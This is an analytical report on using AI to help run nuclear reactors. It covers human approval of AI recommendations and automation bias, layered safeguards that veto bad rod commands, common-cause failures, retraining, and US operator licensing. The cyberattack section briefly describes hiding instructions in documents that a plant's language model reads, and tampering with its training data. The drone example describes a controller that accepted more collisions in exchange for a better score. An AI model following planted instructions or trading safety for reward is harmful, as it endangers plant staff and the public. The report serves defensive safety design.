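Prometheus, the Idaho project to have AI help design, build and operate a reactor, would go well beyond adjusting one rod. Laboratory director John Wagner told Congress in January 2026 that it could speed up a reactor's schedule by as much as five times and save billions of dollars, POWER reported. The description of the project leaves open which safety systems the AI would be unable to command.

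In February, the laboratory announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The partners plan to train large models on government supercomputers, speed up the laboratory's reactor simulation software, and test NVIDIA computers on site for real-time operations. Two small reactors in Idaho will supply data to check the digital twins. One is NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor dating from 1977. The other is MARVEL, a microreactor designed to produce 85 kilowatts of electricity. The laboratory expects to connect MARVEL to a small local grid in late 2027 or early 2028.

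The February partnership gave Prometheus computing support and the July award gave it $60 million, but neither put AI in charge of a reactor. The Purdue test is related work, not a Prometheus result. The laboratory paid for it from its internal research fund and presents it as a contribution to the wider Genesis Mission. The demonstrated control of an auxiliary rod is still far from Prometheus's goal of a reactor that AI operates with little human help.

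A US military project may test autonomous control on a more demanding reactor. In October 2026, the company SpaceNukes said DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had chosen it to build and test a small fast reactor with Los Alamos National Laboratory (The Vanguard USA, *SpaceNukes wins DARPA Fat Cat deal for Kilopower test*). A fast reactor has no moderator, the material that slows neutrons in most power reactors. An earlier version, tested in 2018, regulated itself passively, but the new one will have control rods that move during operation.

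DARPA wants reactors for spacecraft and undersea use that can change power rapidly. It says the resulting changes in temperature and shape are "too complex for human operators to manage independently". This makes the case for automatic control stronger than it is at most power plants, but conventional predictive control might be enough, without a controller that learns. The announced plans do not specify which method the reactor will use.

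## What a human approver adds

Most AI systems proposed for control rooms would leave the final decision to a licensed operator. The AI diagnoses a fault or suggests a rod movement, and the operator accepts or rejects it. The operator's review protects the plant only from the AI errors that the operator catches.

### What the operator needs

Suppose the AI reports that a feedwater pump has failed and recommends cutting the turbine's output. To check this report, the operator needs information from a different source than the AI's. If both rely on the same failed flow transmitter, their agreement doesn't confirm that the pump has failed.

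The operator also needs time, about three minutes in the tube-rupture example, and enough skill to diagnose the fault without the AI. Finally, the operator must be free to reject the AI's advice without proving it wrong, because early in an upset the crew may know only that some readings don't fit.

### The approval calculation

If the AI is wrong in a share e of its recommendations, and the operator catches a share c of those errors, the share that leads to a wrong action is

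e × (1 − c)

If an AI is wrong once in 100 recommendations, an operator who catches 90 per cent of its errors leaves 1 wrong action in 1,000, and one who catches 30 per cent leaves 7 in 1,000. A 30 per cent catch rate is realistic, since operators and their colleagues corrected only 10 to 50 per cent of human errors in the HuREX data. People may be better or worse at catching an AI's errors.

| Assumed case | AI errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share caught | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
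|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive operator | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| Inattentive operator | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| Half the errors come from a sensor the operator also trusts | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Better AI, but the operator has almost stopped checking | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| Attentive operator who also rejects 1% of good advice | 10 | 90% | 10.9 |

The third case assumes that the operator catches 90 per cent of ordinary errors but only 10 per cent of those from the shared sensor. In the fourth, the AI is ten times more accurate than in the first, yet the plant is hardly any safer. In the last case, the operator makes more wrong decisions than the AI would have made alone, although rejecting good advice often only causes a delay.

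### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias can lower the catch rate in two ways. In an error of omission, the crew misses a problem, such as a worn pump, because the AI raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the crew follows the AI's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, for example by isolating a healthy steam generator.

Requiring approval guards only against errors of commission, because an operator can't reject a recommendation that the AI never made. The AI's silence is especially misleading when other automation hides the fault. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) includes hiding a fault among the ways automation can fail without breaking down. For example, a feedwater controller might open its valve wider to make up for a small leak, keeping the water level normal while the leak continues.

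Automation can also reduce situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what the plant is doing and what it will do next. When the AI fails, an operator who has only approved its commands may have to work out why the flow changed, which an operator who had moved the valves would already know.

Operators' skills fade more slowly when they must approve the AI's decisions. Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of advanced reactors to have trouble staying proficient at critical manual actions they rarely perform. But emergencies are already rare. If a plant has two serious upsets a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew handles one about every two and a half years. Crews therefore keep up their emergency skills mainly in the simulator, and AI need not erode those skills if they do some exercises without it. Everyday skills, such as noticing a drifting reading, are more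 at risk because operators maintain them through the routine work that AI would take over.

### Nuclear simulator experiments

According to the lumberjack model, more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) re-examined four nuclear simulator studies, three from Halden and one from the French utility EDF, and found little support for the model.

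In a 2009 experiment at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when it failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the plant, using test scores, videos, interviews and a button that an expert pressed whenever a crew seemed out of touch. They identified 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed them, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not declined as expected. In the EDF study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how people handled failures. However, the participants in that study were mostly engineers, worked alone and could ignore the automated system.

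The strongest evidence against the model comes from licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation and their handling of failures did not measurably worsen. The study appears to be one of the four in the 2018 review, so it should not count twice.

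*Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared three levels of automation and found the opposite effect on awareness. Greater automation lowered workload but reduced situation awareness, according to the summary by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*. The effect may depend on the design. All this work involved conventional automation, so it is weak evidence about an AI that offers a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

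Watkins and colleagues also ran two experiments for the NRC with university students who had never operated a plant. In the first, 45 students followed an emergency procedure for a total loss of AC power. Software assessed each of the 25 steps and got two wrong. In one version the students had to approve or override every assessment, and in the other the software went ahead unless they objected in time.

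The students responded faster when the software could go ahead, in 7.3 seconds on average instead of 8.8. But they also rated the time pressure higher, at 28 out of 100 instead of 19. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object may have added to the mental load. The experiment did not measure whether the students caught the two errors.

In the second experiment, 31 students approved or rejected the software's output at each of 45 steps, six of which contained an error. At 20 of the steps, they had to reject any proposed power change faster than 50 megawatts a minute. They got 97.3 per cent of these steps right, an average of about half a mistake each. Two of the proposals broke the limit, so even if every mistake was a failure to reject one of them, the students caught at least 73 per cent of the violations. By the same reasoning, they caught at least 53 per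 cent of the errors when checking the state of equipment.

The true catch rates could be much higher, but overall accuracy doesn't show them, because a student who approved everything would have scored 90 per cent on the power changes and 88 per cent on the equipment checks. The report's measure of "automation dependence" doesn't help either, because for these two tasks it counts a correct rejection as dependence.

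The students also had to watch 12 gauges and tap any that fell below 20 per cent. They caught 58 per cent of the drops, even though they rated their overall workload at just 17 out of 100. Licensed operators train for this kind of monitoring and might do better. Still, the result suggests that a person with little to do won't necessarily notice what goes wrong.

Watkins and colleagues describe the students in the first experiment as too distrustful of a highly reliable system. But the software was wrong in 2 of 25 steps, which would be a terrible record in a control room, so considerable distrust was reasonable.

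Korean researchers have also studied the design of diagnostic aids. Kim and Seong (2003), in *Strategy-Based Evaluation of Information Aids for the Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants*, tested four types of aid with 24 graduate students and assessed how well each aid suited the ways operators look for faults. More than twenty years later, Cho and Lee, in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, write that AI diagnosis performs strongly but that there has been little discussion of how to present its results to operators.

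### Stein's evidence from medicine and aviation

Other fields have better figures on how people respond to wrong advice. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) collects many of them. Stein works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, and is mainly concerned with regulators who use AI to review safety documents over months or years.

In one experiment, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. In another, trainee doctors' accuracy at reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 per cent when researchers gave them wrong computer interpretations. Across several studies, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after receiving automated advice.

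Pilots have made the same kind of mistake. In a simulator, some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying beforehand that they would not. Stein also cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had missed. This matters for control rooms, where crew members are supposed to catch each other's mistakes.

These results don't mean that people do worse with AI overall. If a share p of the clinicians' cases came with biased advice, a cautious estimate of the average change in accuracy would be

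(1 − p) × 2.9 − p × 11.3

percentage points. This is positive as long as p is below about 20 per cent, and at 1 per cent the clinicians would gain about 2.8 points. The estimate is rough, because an occasional error from a trusted adviser may be harder to catch than a steady bias. Even so, automation bias is a better argument against relying on the operator as a safeguard than against giving the operator advice.

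The medical rates may not apply to control rooms. A crew that isolates the wrong steam generator can see the water keep rising in the damaged one, while a clinician reading a written case gets no response from the patient. Crews also have written procedures and redundant instruments. But they may have only minutes to decide, and the pilots' behaviour suggests that good intentions are not enough under those conditions.

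Stein's argument about habit applies better to plant operators. Reviewers may gradually stop checking an AI that is nearly always right, and a crew that used the same software every shift could do the same. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulation because large-scale use has barely begun. Plants should therefore measure this risk, but the argument doesn't establish how fast operators' checking would decline.

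### Remedies

For conclusions with serious safety consequences, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to form a judgement before seeing the AI's output. A regulator has time for this, but a crew that diagnosed a ruptured tube before looking at the AI's answer would lose most of the time the AI could save. Forming a judgement first also doesn't always prevent errors, since the clinicians who switched to wrong answers had already given correct ones.

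A plant could instead show the AI's diagnosis to the crew immediately but keep it from the shift technical adviser, who would make a separate diagnosis. The two diagnoses would have to match before the crew did anything hard to undo, such as stopping the emergency cooling pumps. This would preserve an independent opinion without delaying the first actions, though it would need testing with real crews.

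Stein also recommends that AI tools prominently display their confidence, assumptions and known limits. Giving users extra information has had mixed results in experiments. When researchers added explanations to the biased medical AI, clinicians' accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without explanations, and the difference could have been due to chance. Watkins and colleagues describe a control room study in which an interface that showed what the automation was doing improved operators' awareness and trust but made them worse at detecting disturbances, possibly because they had too much to watch.

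Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias, though it doesn't eliminate it, and that exposing people to deliberate failures works better than just warning them. Nuclear plants could easily add this to their simulator training by running some exercises without the AI and having it give wrong advice in others.

Such exercises would also measure the catch rate. If crews caught 27 of 30 planted errors, the true rate would lie between about 73 and 98 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Thirty trials are enough to distinguish a good check from one that catches 30 per cent of errors, whereas comparing the accuracy of an AI and a crew could take thousands. As with other simulator results, the measured rate would probably be higher than the rate in a real plant.

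### Restricting the AI when the operator is overloaded

Another approach is to adjust what the AI is allowed to do based on the operator's state. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *NuHF-Claw*, which they tried on a simulator of a Chinese gas-cooled reactor. The system diagnoses the event and matches the written procedure to the control screens. It then simulates how long a person would take to find, remember and carry out each step, while a language model estimates the chance of human error from conditions such as workload and stress.

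The system also estimates the chance of running out of time. It assumes that the time a task requires follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed bell curve, with a spread of 0.28. If the median time is m and the time available is A, the chance of running out is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(A/m) / 0.28)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a task with a median time of 10 minutes, the chance is about 7 per cent if the crew has 15 minutes and 0.7 per cent if it has 20.

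A "safety gate" combines the estimates. When the risk is low, the software may help the operator move between screens. When the risk is high, it can only make suggestions, and the operator must approve each one before it takes effect.

The gate stops the software from acting alone at a dangerous moment, but it gives an extra checking task to an operator the system has just rated as overloaded. In the published example, the system rated the time pressure at 100 out of 100 for one operator and 20 for each of two colleagues. A better rule might send the approval to a colleague. The error estimate can also take up to two and a half minutes, which is more time than the AI's advice would save an average crew in the tube-rupture example.

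Xiao and colleagues recruited only three graduate students for their trial, although they later refer to six participants. They compared the system's predictions with the students' cursor movements and workload ratings, but did not test whether the gate helped anyone reject bad advice. A wider review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that adaptive automation improved task performance, but found limited evidence that it helped operators recognise when automation had failed. Estimating workload also has an advantage over asking operators about it, because in NRC research both students and operators rated their workload lower than physiological measurements suggested.

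### One operator, several reactors

Approving every action becomes impractical when one person oversees many reactors. If there are N reactors, each requests k approvals an hour and each check takes m minutes, the share of the operator's time spent on approvals is

N × k × m / 60

If ten reactors each sent two requests an hour and each check took three minutes, approvals would fill one operator's entire hour. The owner would have to hire more operators, shorten the checks or let the AI act while the operator watched.

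An operator who only watches gets no prompt to look at a particular action. Suppose an AI made one error in every 100 actions, and a remote operator noticed 58 per cent of them, the same rate as the students watching gauges. About 4 errors in every 1,000 actions would go uncaught, and even the errors the operator noticed would already have started to affect the plant. The students' task was too different from the operator's for this to be a forecast, but the calculation illustrates why watching may be a weaker check than approving.

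Morrow and Hughes Green also warn that operators may act on the wrong reactor, and that sudden bursts of work may follow long quiet periods. Remote operators would depend on communication links that might degrade during an emergency. Small reactors are often said to need fewer operators because they are more automated, but the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) cautions that reliable data do not yet exist.

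Supervision may still be the better choice for a reactor that stays safe without its operator, since a missed error would mainly reduce output. An operator who has to approve twenty requests an hour may approve an important one by reflex. A sensible compromise would let the AI make small, reversible adjustments by itself and require approval only for rare actions with serious consequences.

### Responsibility without control

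An approver who can't realistically catch an error may still take the blame for it. Stein gives the example of the Patriot air-defence system in the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had wrongly classified as threats, and three people died. A later analysis traced unwarranted trust in the system to development, training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. Blaming only the operators would have left the other causes in place, as it would have at Three Mile Island.

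Making someone responsible can improve the check. In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission, while simply having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. This is a reason to name the person who approves an action. But accountability can't make up for missing information, and even a conscientious operator has nothing to check if they see only the AI's conclusion.

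An operator who catches only 30 per cent of the AI's errors is still of some value, and may have information the AI lacks, for instance that a maintenance team is working on a valve. The danger is that designers will overestimate how many errors operators catch. If they assume 90 per cent in the safety case and the real figure is 30 per cent, the plant will have seven times as many wrong actions as they expect.

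Stein recommends tracking how often reviewers change the AI's output, how thoroughly they check it and how many planted errors they detect. The planted errors are essential, since refusals could fall either because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking. If managers make operators justify every refusal but never an approval, operators will learn to approve. A plant that wants a real check has to accept some refusals that later prove unnecessary, including some that lose it a day's output.

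## Keeping a wrong output from moving the plant

Operators will miss some of an AI's errors, so a plant needs other ways to stop a wrong output from moving a rod or valve to the wrong position. Engineers can restrict the AI's connections, limit the commands it can send, check each command against the physics of the reactor, and keep a conventional system ready to take over.

### Where the safety claim rests

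A plant's owner has to justify every claim in its safety case, so it matters whether the case depends on the AI being right or on other equipment protecting the plant when the AI is wrong. Bye prefers to depend on the other equipment, and reasons from the three questions the NRC uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Confining and testing a learned controller addresses the first two, and conventional back-up systems limit the consequences. Bye does not think the safety systems themselves are ready for AI, since the industry is still wary of using ordinary digital equipment in them.

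The AI's error rate still affects safety under this arrangement. Suppose the reactor protection system fails once in 100,000 demands. If the AI causes one dangerous rod movement a year, the plant can expect an unprotected movement every 100,000 years. If it causes ten a year, the interval falls to 10,000 years with the same protection system. The equipment around the AI therefore has to keep bad commands rare as well as protect the plant when they occur.

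### One bad rod command

In the simplified reactor from the earlier power cut, each step of rod movement eventually changes power by half a percentage point. The reactor is at 90 per cent and the crew wants 100, so the rods should come out 20 steps. The AI orders 80 steps, which would take power towards 130 per cent. In this example, the rods can move at 48 steps a minute and the protection system scrams the reactor at 109 per cent, a typical setting.

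| Safeguards between the AI and the rods | Steps withdrawn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | Power passes 109% after 1 minute 50 seconds |
| Speed limit of 12 steps a minute | 80 | Power passes 109% after about 4½ minutes |
| Speed limit, and at most 24 steps in total | 24 | Power levels off at 102% |
| Speed limit, and a physics check that rejects anything above 102% | 0 | Power stays at 90% |
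| The same, but the power sensor is stuck at 80% and the AI orders 40 steps | 40 | Power passes 109% after about 6 minutes |

If the AI only advises, engineers can put it behind a one-way hardware link, which lets plant readings out but nothing back in. A wrong number then appears on a screen and moves the rods only if an operator enters it. The NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) accepts such hardware as one way to keep intruders out of safety-related equipment. The barrier fails if someone bypasses it with a laptop or temporary cable, and Bye warns about hidden links of this kind. An AI that moves the rods itself needs a path back into the plant, so a one-way link cannot protect the rod controls from it, though it can still protect the reactor protection system.

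The speed limit gives the crew more time but does not change the final power level. The limit on total movement restricts how far the power can change, provided that the AI cannot send the command again. A fixed limit also does not account for the state of the plant. It would allow a 20-step withdrawal at full power, which would take the reactor to 110 per cent.

A physics check would catch that command because it calculates the result before the rods move. However, the check needs the right starting power and an accurate model. In the last row of the table, the AI and the check both take the reactor to be at 80 per cent, so the check calculates that a 40-step withdrawal would bring it to exactly 100. If each step now changes power by 0.7 points but the model still uses 0.5, the check calculates that a 24-step withdrawal from 90 per cent would reach 102, when it would actually end near 107.

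After rejecting a command, the system can hold the rods still or hand over to a conventional controller. The conventional controller has to start from the rods' current position, or the handover will disturb the plant. Designers often trigger the handover with a watchdog timer, which the computer must keep resetting to show that it is still running. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), a study by Idaho National Laboratory, lists watchdogs that fail to act or that act when the computer is healthy. A watchdog also cannot detect wrong commands from a computer that keeps resetting the timer. If the conventional controller uses the stuck power sensor, it will withdraw the rods too.

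An operator can take over by hand, but without the speed limit they have less than two minutes to notice the movement and stop it before the scram. The switch to manual control should physically disconnect the AI. If manual commands pass through the same computer as the AI's commands, one failure can disable both.

The reactor protection system is the last barrier to the rod withdrawal. US design criteria require it to protect the fuel after any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, including an accidental rod withdrawal. NRC reviewers check reactor trip systems against that criterion (NRC, 1997). One stuck sensor should not defeat the system, because two of the other three channels can still trigger the scram. The system could fail if technicians set all four channels to the same wrong value, or if the channels shared a software fault.

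Research reactors may have weaker separation between the protection system and other equipment. NRC guidance for non-power facilities says most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without isolating the two. The Purdue digital twin had a one-way link anyway, but a successful AI trial at another research reactor might provide little evidence about the separation a power plant needs.

A scram cannot undo every bad command. If an AI stops the emergency cooling pumps during a leak, the core can overheat even with the control rods already in. An interlock could keep the pumps running until separate sensors showed that the coolant was cold enough and its pressure under control. After a tube rupture, though, a failed sensor could make the interlock keep the pumps on when the crew needed to stop them. The crew would need an override, and the AI must not have access to it.

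### GURU's three tiers

Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, propose a design in which the result of a physics check is final. They work for MSBAI, the Los Angeles company that develops GURU, a software system for engineering and operations. One intended use is a transportable microreactor that would run without an on-site crew, supervised remotely by a person. Its power would depend on the angle of rotating control drums.

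In the lowest tier, learned models suggest and rank drum movements but cannot carry them out. A second tier compares each suggestion and its predicted result with the live state of the reactor, and sets the suggestion aside if the predictions have drifted too far from the readings. The top tier, a simplified physics model that engineers would have certified in advance for a defined range of conditions, can veto any movement.

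Before a command reached the drums, the system would run about 100 variations of it through the physics model and rate the results against limits covering reactivity, fuel temperature, the heat pipes that cool the core, and basic conservation laws. Good scores on the other limits could not offset breaking one. If the reactor left the certified range, a conventional protection system would take over and the software would alert the supervisor.

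If the microreactor's software proposed the equivalent of the 80-step withdrawal, every variation would show far too much power, and the system would reject the command. A command near the limit is harder to judge. If 100 randomly chosen variations all pass, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that no more than about 3 per cent of the possible cases would fail. They would do better to deliberately include the worst plausible combinations, such as a drum with an unusually strong effect and a sensor that reads low.

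The paper separates what exists from what its authors plan, and most of the protection belongs to the plan.

| Part of the reactor design | Status |
|---|---|
| Detailed neutron-physics model | Tested against published benchmarks; within 0.06% of the measured neutron multiplication in HTR-10, a research reactor |
| Predictive controller for the drums | Prototype in simulation, with simplified equations for power and temperature |
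| Detector for abnormal readings | Prototype, which responded to disturbances the researchers added to microreactor data |
| Gate that blocks commands before they reach the drums | Designed |
| Handover to the human supervisor | Designed |
| Physics check with about 100 variations | Research target |

No one has therefore yet measured how many bad reactor commands the gate would stop. The best evidence for the approach comes from GURU's work on aircraft aerodynamics. When the researchers switched off the written rules in an earlier version, its simulation grids captured 85 per cent of the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface, down from 98 per cent. In another case, a learned model assigned 90 per cent confidence to settings that made a simulation fail, and the physics software exposed the mistake. Discovering a mistake through a failed simulation only wastes computer time, but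 a reactor command would already have moved equipment by the time it failed.

GURU's simulations of drone teams show why a veto matters. The controller loses points for letting aircraft get too close, but no separate check prevents it. Between two versions of the software, the share of missions that succeeded rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. A reactor controller that only lost points for high fuel temperature could likewise accept a hotter core to follow demand more closely.

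The design is also vulnerable to errors in its physics simulations, and a veto does not remove that weakness. Grosvenor and colleagues plan to train the learned models on detailed simulations and derive the top tier from the same simulations. If those simulations understated the effect of a drum, both the models and the top tier could classify a dangerous movement as safe. Comparing predictions with live readings might reveal the error, but only in conditions the reactor had already reached.

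### Safety classification and software standards

US regulation sorts plant equipment into nonsafety, important to safety and safety-related, and NRC guidance treats safety-related equipment as a subset of equipment important to safety. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an AI system built into a plant's instruments and controls must meet the requirements for that equipment, and the system's function and safety class determine how strict those requirements are. All the AI in use at plants at the time was nonsafety.

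This gives designers a good reason to keep the AI nonsafety and put the protection in something simpler. However, a component's classification depends on whether the plant's safety analysis relies on it. If a microreactor's analysis relies on a physics check to stop a drum movement, the check will probably have to be safety-related. At a large plant that already has a protection system, the same check could remain nonsafety and serve mainly to avoid needless scrams.

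The main US standard for safety systems is IEEE 603, and a companion, IEEE 7-4.3.2, covers programmable devices. The NRC draft explains that the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 requires safety systems to be predictable and repeatable, meaning that the same inputs under the same conditions must always produce the same output. The processing between sensor and safety device must also be independent of the system's redundant channels and of outside systems. An AI running on a distant cloud service would have great difficulty meeting that requirement.

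Engineers can make a neural network repeatable by fixing its weights after training. Language models usually generate words partly at random, but developers can turn that off. Other safety software practices are harder to apply to a neural network. Developers normally write down each requirement, link it to the code that carries it out, and have independent reviewers check both. If the requirement is to scram at 109 per cent, a reviewer can find the line with that number. The small language model that wrote rod commands in the earlier experiment has 360 million parameters, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. A reviewer can confirm that the code multiplies the numbers correctly and still not know what the model will do with unfamiliar readings.

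A simple gate is far easier to examine. Suppose it uses whole-number values for power from 0 to 120 per cent, rod position from 0 to 180 steps, and a command from 180 steps in to 180 steps out. There are 121 × 181 × 361, or about 7.9 million, possible combinations, and a computer testing a thousand a second could try them all in a little over two hours. The diagnostic window described earlier held 6,000 numbers, and even if each could take only two values, nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Testing every case proves that the gate follows its rule, but engineers still have to show that the rule is right.

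### Thirty thousand tests

When engineers cannot test every case, they can test a sample and estimate the failure rate. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent, so

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 47,400. According to the NRC study, 1 in 10,000 is also the threshold for the strictest of four reliability levels in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics that act on demand.

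Real events are too rare to supply these tests. US plants had about 340 unexpected reactor trips between 2016 and 2023, and at that rate the whole fleet would take about 700 years to produce 30,000. A simulator running one test a minute would complete that many in three weeks.

The simulator's tests count in full only if they are independent and represent the demands the system will face. Suppose an engineer runs each of 300 accident scenarios 100 times with different sensor noise. If the noise never changes the outcome, the 30,000 runs give no more information than 300, which can show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Missing scenarios are a bigger problem. If 1 real demand in 1,000 involves conditions the simulator cannot reproduce, and the AI fails in all of them, its failure rate is at least ten times the target however many tests it passes. The simulators used to train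 the Three Mile Island operators had this kind of gap.

The claim is much easier to test if it is split between the AI and a separate check. If the AI is wrong less than once in 100 demands, and the check misses fewer than 1 in 100 of its errors, fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 leads to a wrong action. About 300 tests of the AI without an error, and 300 bad commands all caught by the check, would support those two figures. Multiplying them is valid only if the check is no more likely to fail when the AI does.

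### When the AI and its check fail together

Suppose a tenth of the AI's errors come from a flaw that the check shares, such as the same wrong simulation data, and the check misses all of those. It still catches 99 per cent of the rest. The rate of wrong actions is then

0.01 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about 11 in 10,000 instead of 1. This is a common-cause failure, and the shared flaw accounts for nearly all of the risk.

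Identical software in identical hardware can contain the same hidden fault, and one set of conditions can trigger it in every copy at once. The NRC recognised this problem in ordinary software when microprocessor-based safety systems arrived in US plants in the 1980s (Alvarado and Arndt, 2019).

Analysts often describe the risk with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all its redundant copies. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. With a beta factor of 0.05, which an industry research body has proposed for well-engineered digital equipment, both would fail together about once in 200,000. For identical software, analysts often assume a beta factor of 1, so both fail together once in 10,000 and the second channel adds no protection. The same assumption fits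 two copies of one neural network. Two different networks trained on the same data presumably fall somewhere in between, but according to the NRC study, there is too little data to set such values even for conventional software.

The study searched 1,580 event reports that US plants filed from 2016 to 2023. It found 43 involving digital equipment, 23 of them hardware failures and 20 software failures. Digital failures caused 19 of the roughly 340 unexpected trips. Turbine control and feedwater control accounted for about two-fifths of the failures, and the reactor protection system for about 7 per cent. Most of the software failures came from design errors, wrong logic or wrong settings, which every copy of a program would share. An earlier review of 97 digital events classed 18 as actual or potential common-cause failures.

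These counts do not give a failure rate. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), which summarises the same work, explains that plants do not consistently record how many devices they have, how long each runs or how often it has to act. In a larger industry database, the cause was unknown for 61 per cent of software-related events and 89 per cent of hardware-related events. Because the study covers conventional digital systems, it provides evidence about how software fails but not about how often an AI would fail.

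Grosvenor and colleagues cite the study for the view that nobody can reliably quantify the chance of a built-in software fault, and conclude that a learned controller's average accuracy cannot be the basis for safety. The study reports that engineers generally hold this view, but that risk analysts estimate the chance from data, models and expert judgement. One such estimate of total software failure, for a reactor trip system, was 1.87 in 10,000. The case for an independent check holds whichever group is right, because high average accuracy can hide a shared fault.

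Liu and colleagues also distinguish a fault that disables redundant copies of one system from a fault that affects several different systems. An AI could cause the second kind if it used one mistaken diagnosis to advise on both feedwater and control rods. If ten microreactors in a fleet run the same model, a condition that makes the model err at one reactor, such as a regional grid disturbance, could make it err at all ten while a single remote operator is on duty.

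The usual defence is diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways, as the US-APWR's analogue backup does. A useful check on an AI would use different sensors and a different method, come from different developers, and not be trained on the AI's training data. A second language model from another company adds less diversity than it seems to if both models were trained on similar text.

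### Changes after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a neural network, and a model that improves on one type of accident may get worse on another. Editing a conventional program can also have unexpected effects, but a reviewer can see which lines changed.

Grosvenor and colleagues number each version of a model and repeat old tests on a new version before using it, to check that it has kept its earlier abilities. This catches only the losses that the tests cover. If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 30,000 tests, those tests are no longer an independent sample, and developers need a fresh set for the 95 per cent figure to hold.

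A network that is never retrained can become less accurate over an operating cycle, because the effect of a control rod changes as the fuel burns. Engineers could keep the network fixed and supply the measured rod effect as one of its inputs. If they do retrain it, they should avoid recalibrating the physics check at the same time with the same data, because a sensor that had drifted would introduce the same error into both. An owner with several reactors can also run the new version at one site first, without connecting it to the controls, and compare its commands with those of the old version.

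### Cyberattack

Thirty thousand tests without a failure are good evidence about ordinary demands, but they provide little evidence about attacks, because an attacker can search for the rare input that produces a dangerous command. The NRC study leaves cybersecurity largely to separate research.

A one-way link stops an intruder from sending commands through it, but false information can still reach the AI from the plant side. If an attacker alters a flow reading before it leaves the plant, the AI may recommend the wrong action, and the operator may carry it out. An attacker could also tamper with the training data or replace the model file during an update. If the AI is a language model that searches plant documents, someone could hide instructions in a document, and the model might follow them.

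Bye notes that nuclear plants have no direct connection between office systems and plant controls, but that a weak link may exist. Defenders already use AI against cyberattacks, and Bye expects attackers to use it too. An AI that needs regular updates from its supplier gives attackers another way in. Plants can require a digital signature on each new version. The signature shows that the supplier approved the file, but not that the supplier's training data were sound.

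The limits on rod movement help against attackers as well as errors, but an attacker who knows the limits can stay just within them. A series of permitted 24-step withdrawals could move the rods as far as a blocked 80-step command would have, so the gate has to track total movement and the reactor's actual power. The gate also has to run on a computer that the AI cannot reprogram. A backup made of analogue circuits has no software for an intruder to change, but it responds only to the few conditions its designers wired into it.

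## Who may lawfully act on the controls

A plant's owner may let an AI do only what the law allows, even if the limits and checks around the AI would let it do more. US law is a useful example because the NRC licenses the people who work a reactor's controls and is now writing separate rules for reactors that depend less on their operators.

### Licences for people

The Atomic Energy Act defines an operator as "any individual who manipulates the controls" of a nuclear facility. Section 107 requires the NRC to set uniform conditions for licensing operators, determine their qualifications and issue their licences. Because the Act refers to individuals, neither a company nor a computer program can hold an operator's licence.

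The NRC's detailed rules are in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). A licence lasts up to six years. Besides passing the examinations, its holder needs a medical examination every two years and has to stay in practice, normally by working at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the post each quarter. The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence for a wilful violation or for conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation.

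The company that runs the plant holds a separate licence for the facility. Most of the rules about who may operate the controls are conditions of that licence, set out in section 50.54, so the company violates its licence if it lets an unauthorised person operate the controls.

"Controls" here means only equipment whose manipulation directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. Control rods are the clearest example. Cutting the turbine's output also changes reactor power, but only indirectly, by warming the coolant. The turbine controls therefore fit better in a second category, equipment "other than controls" that may affect reactivity or power, which has slightly looser rules.

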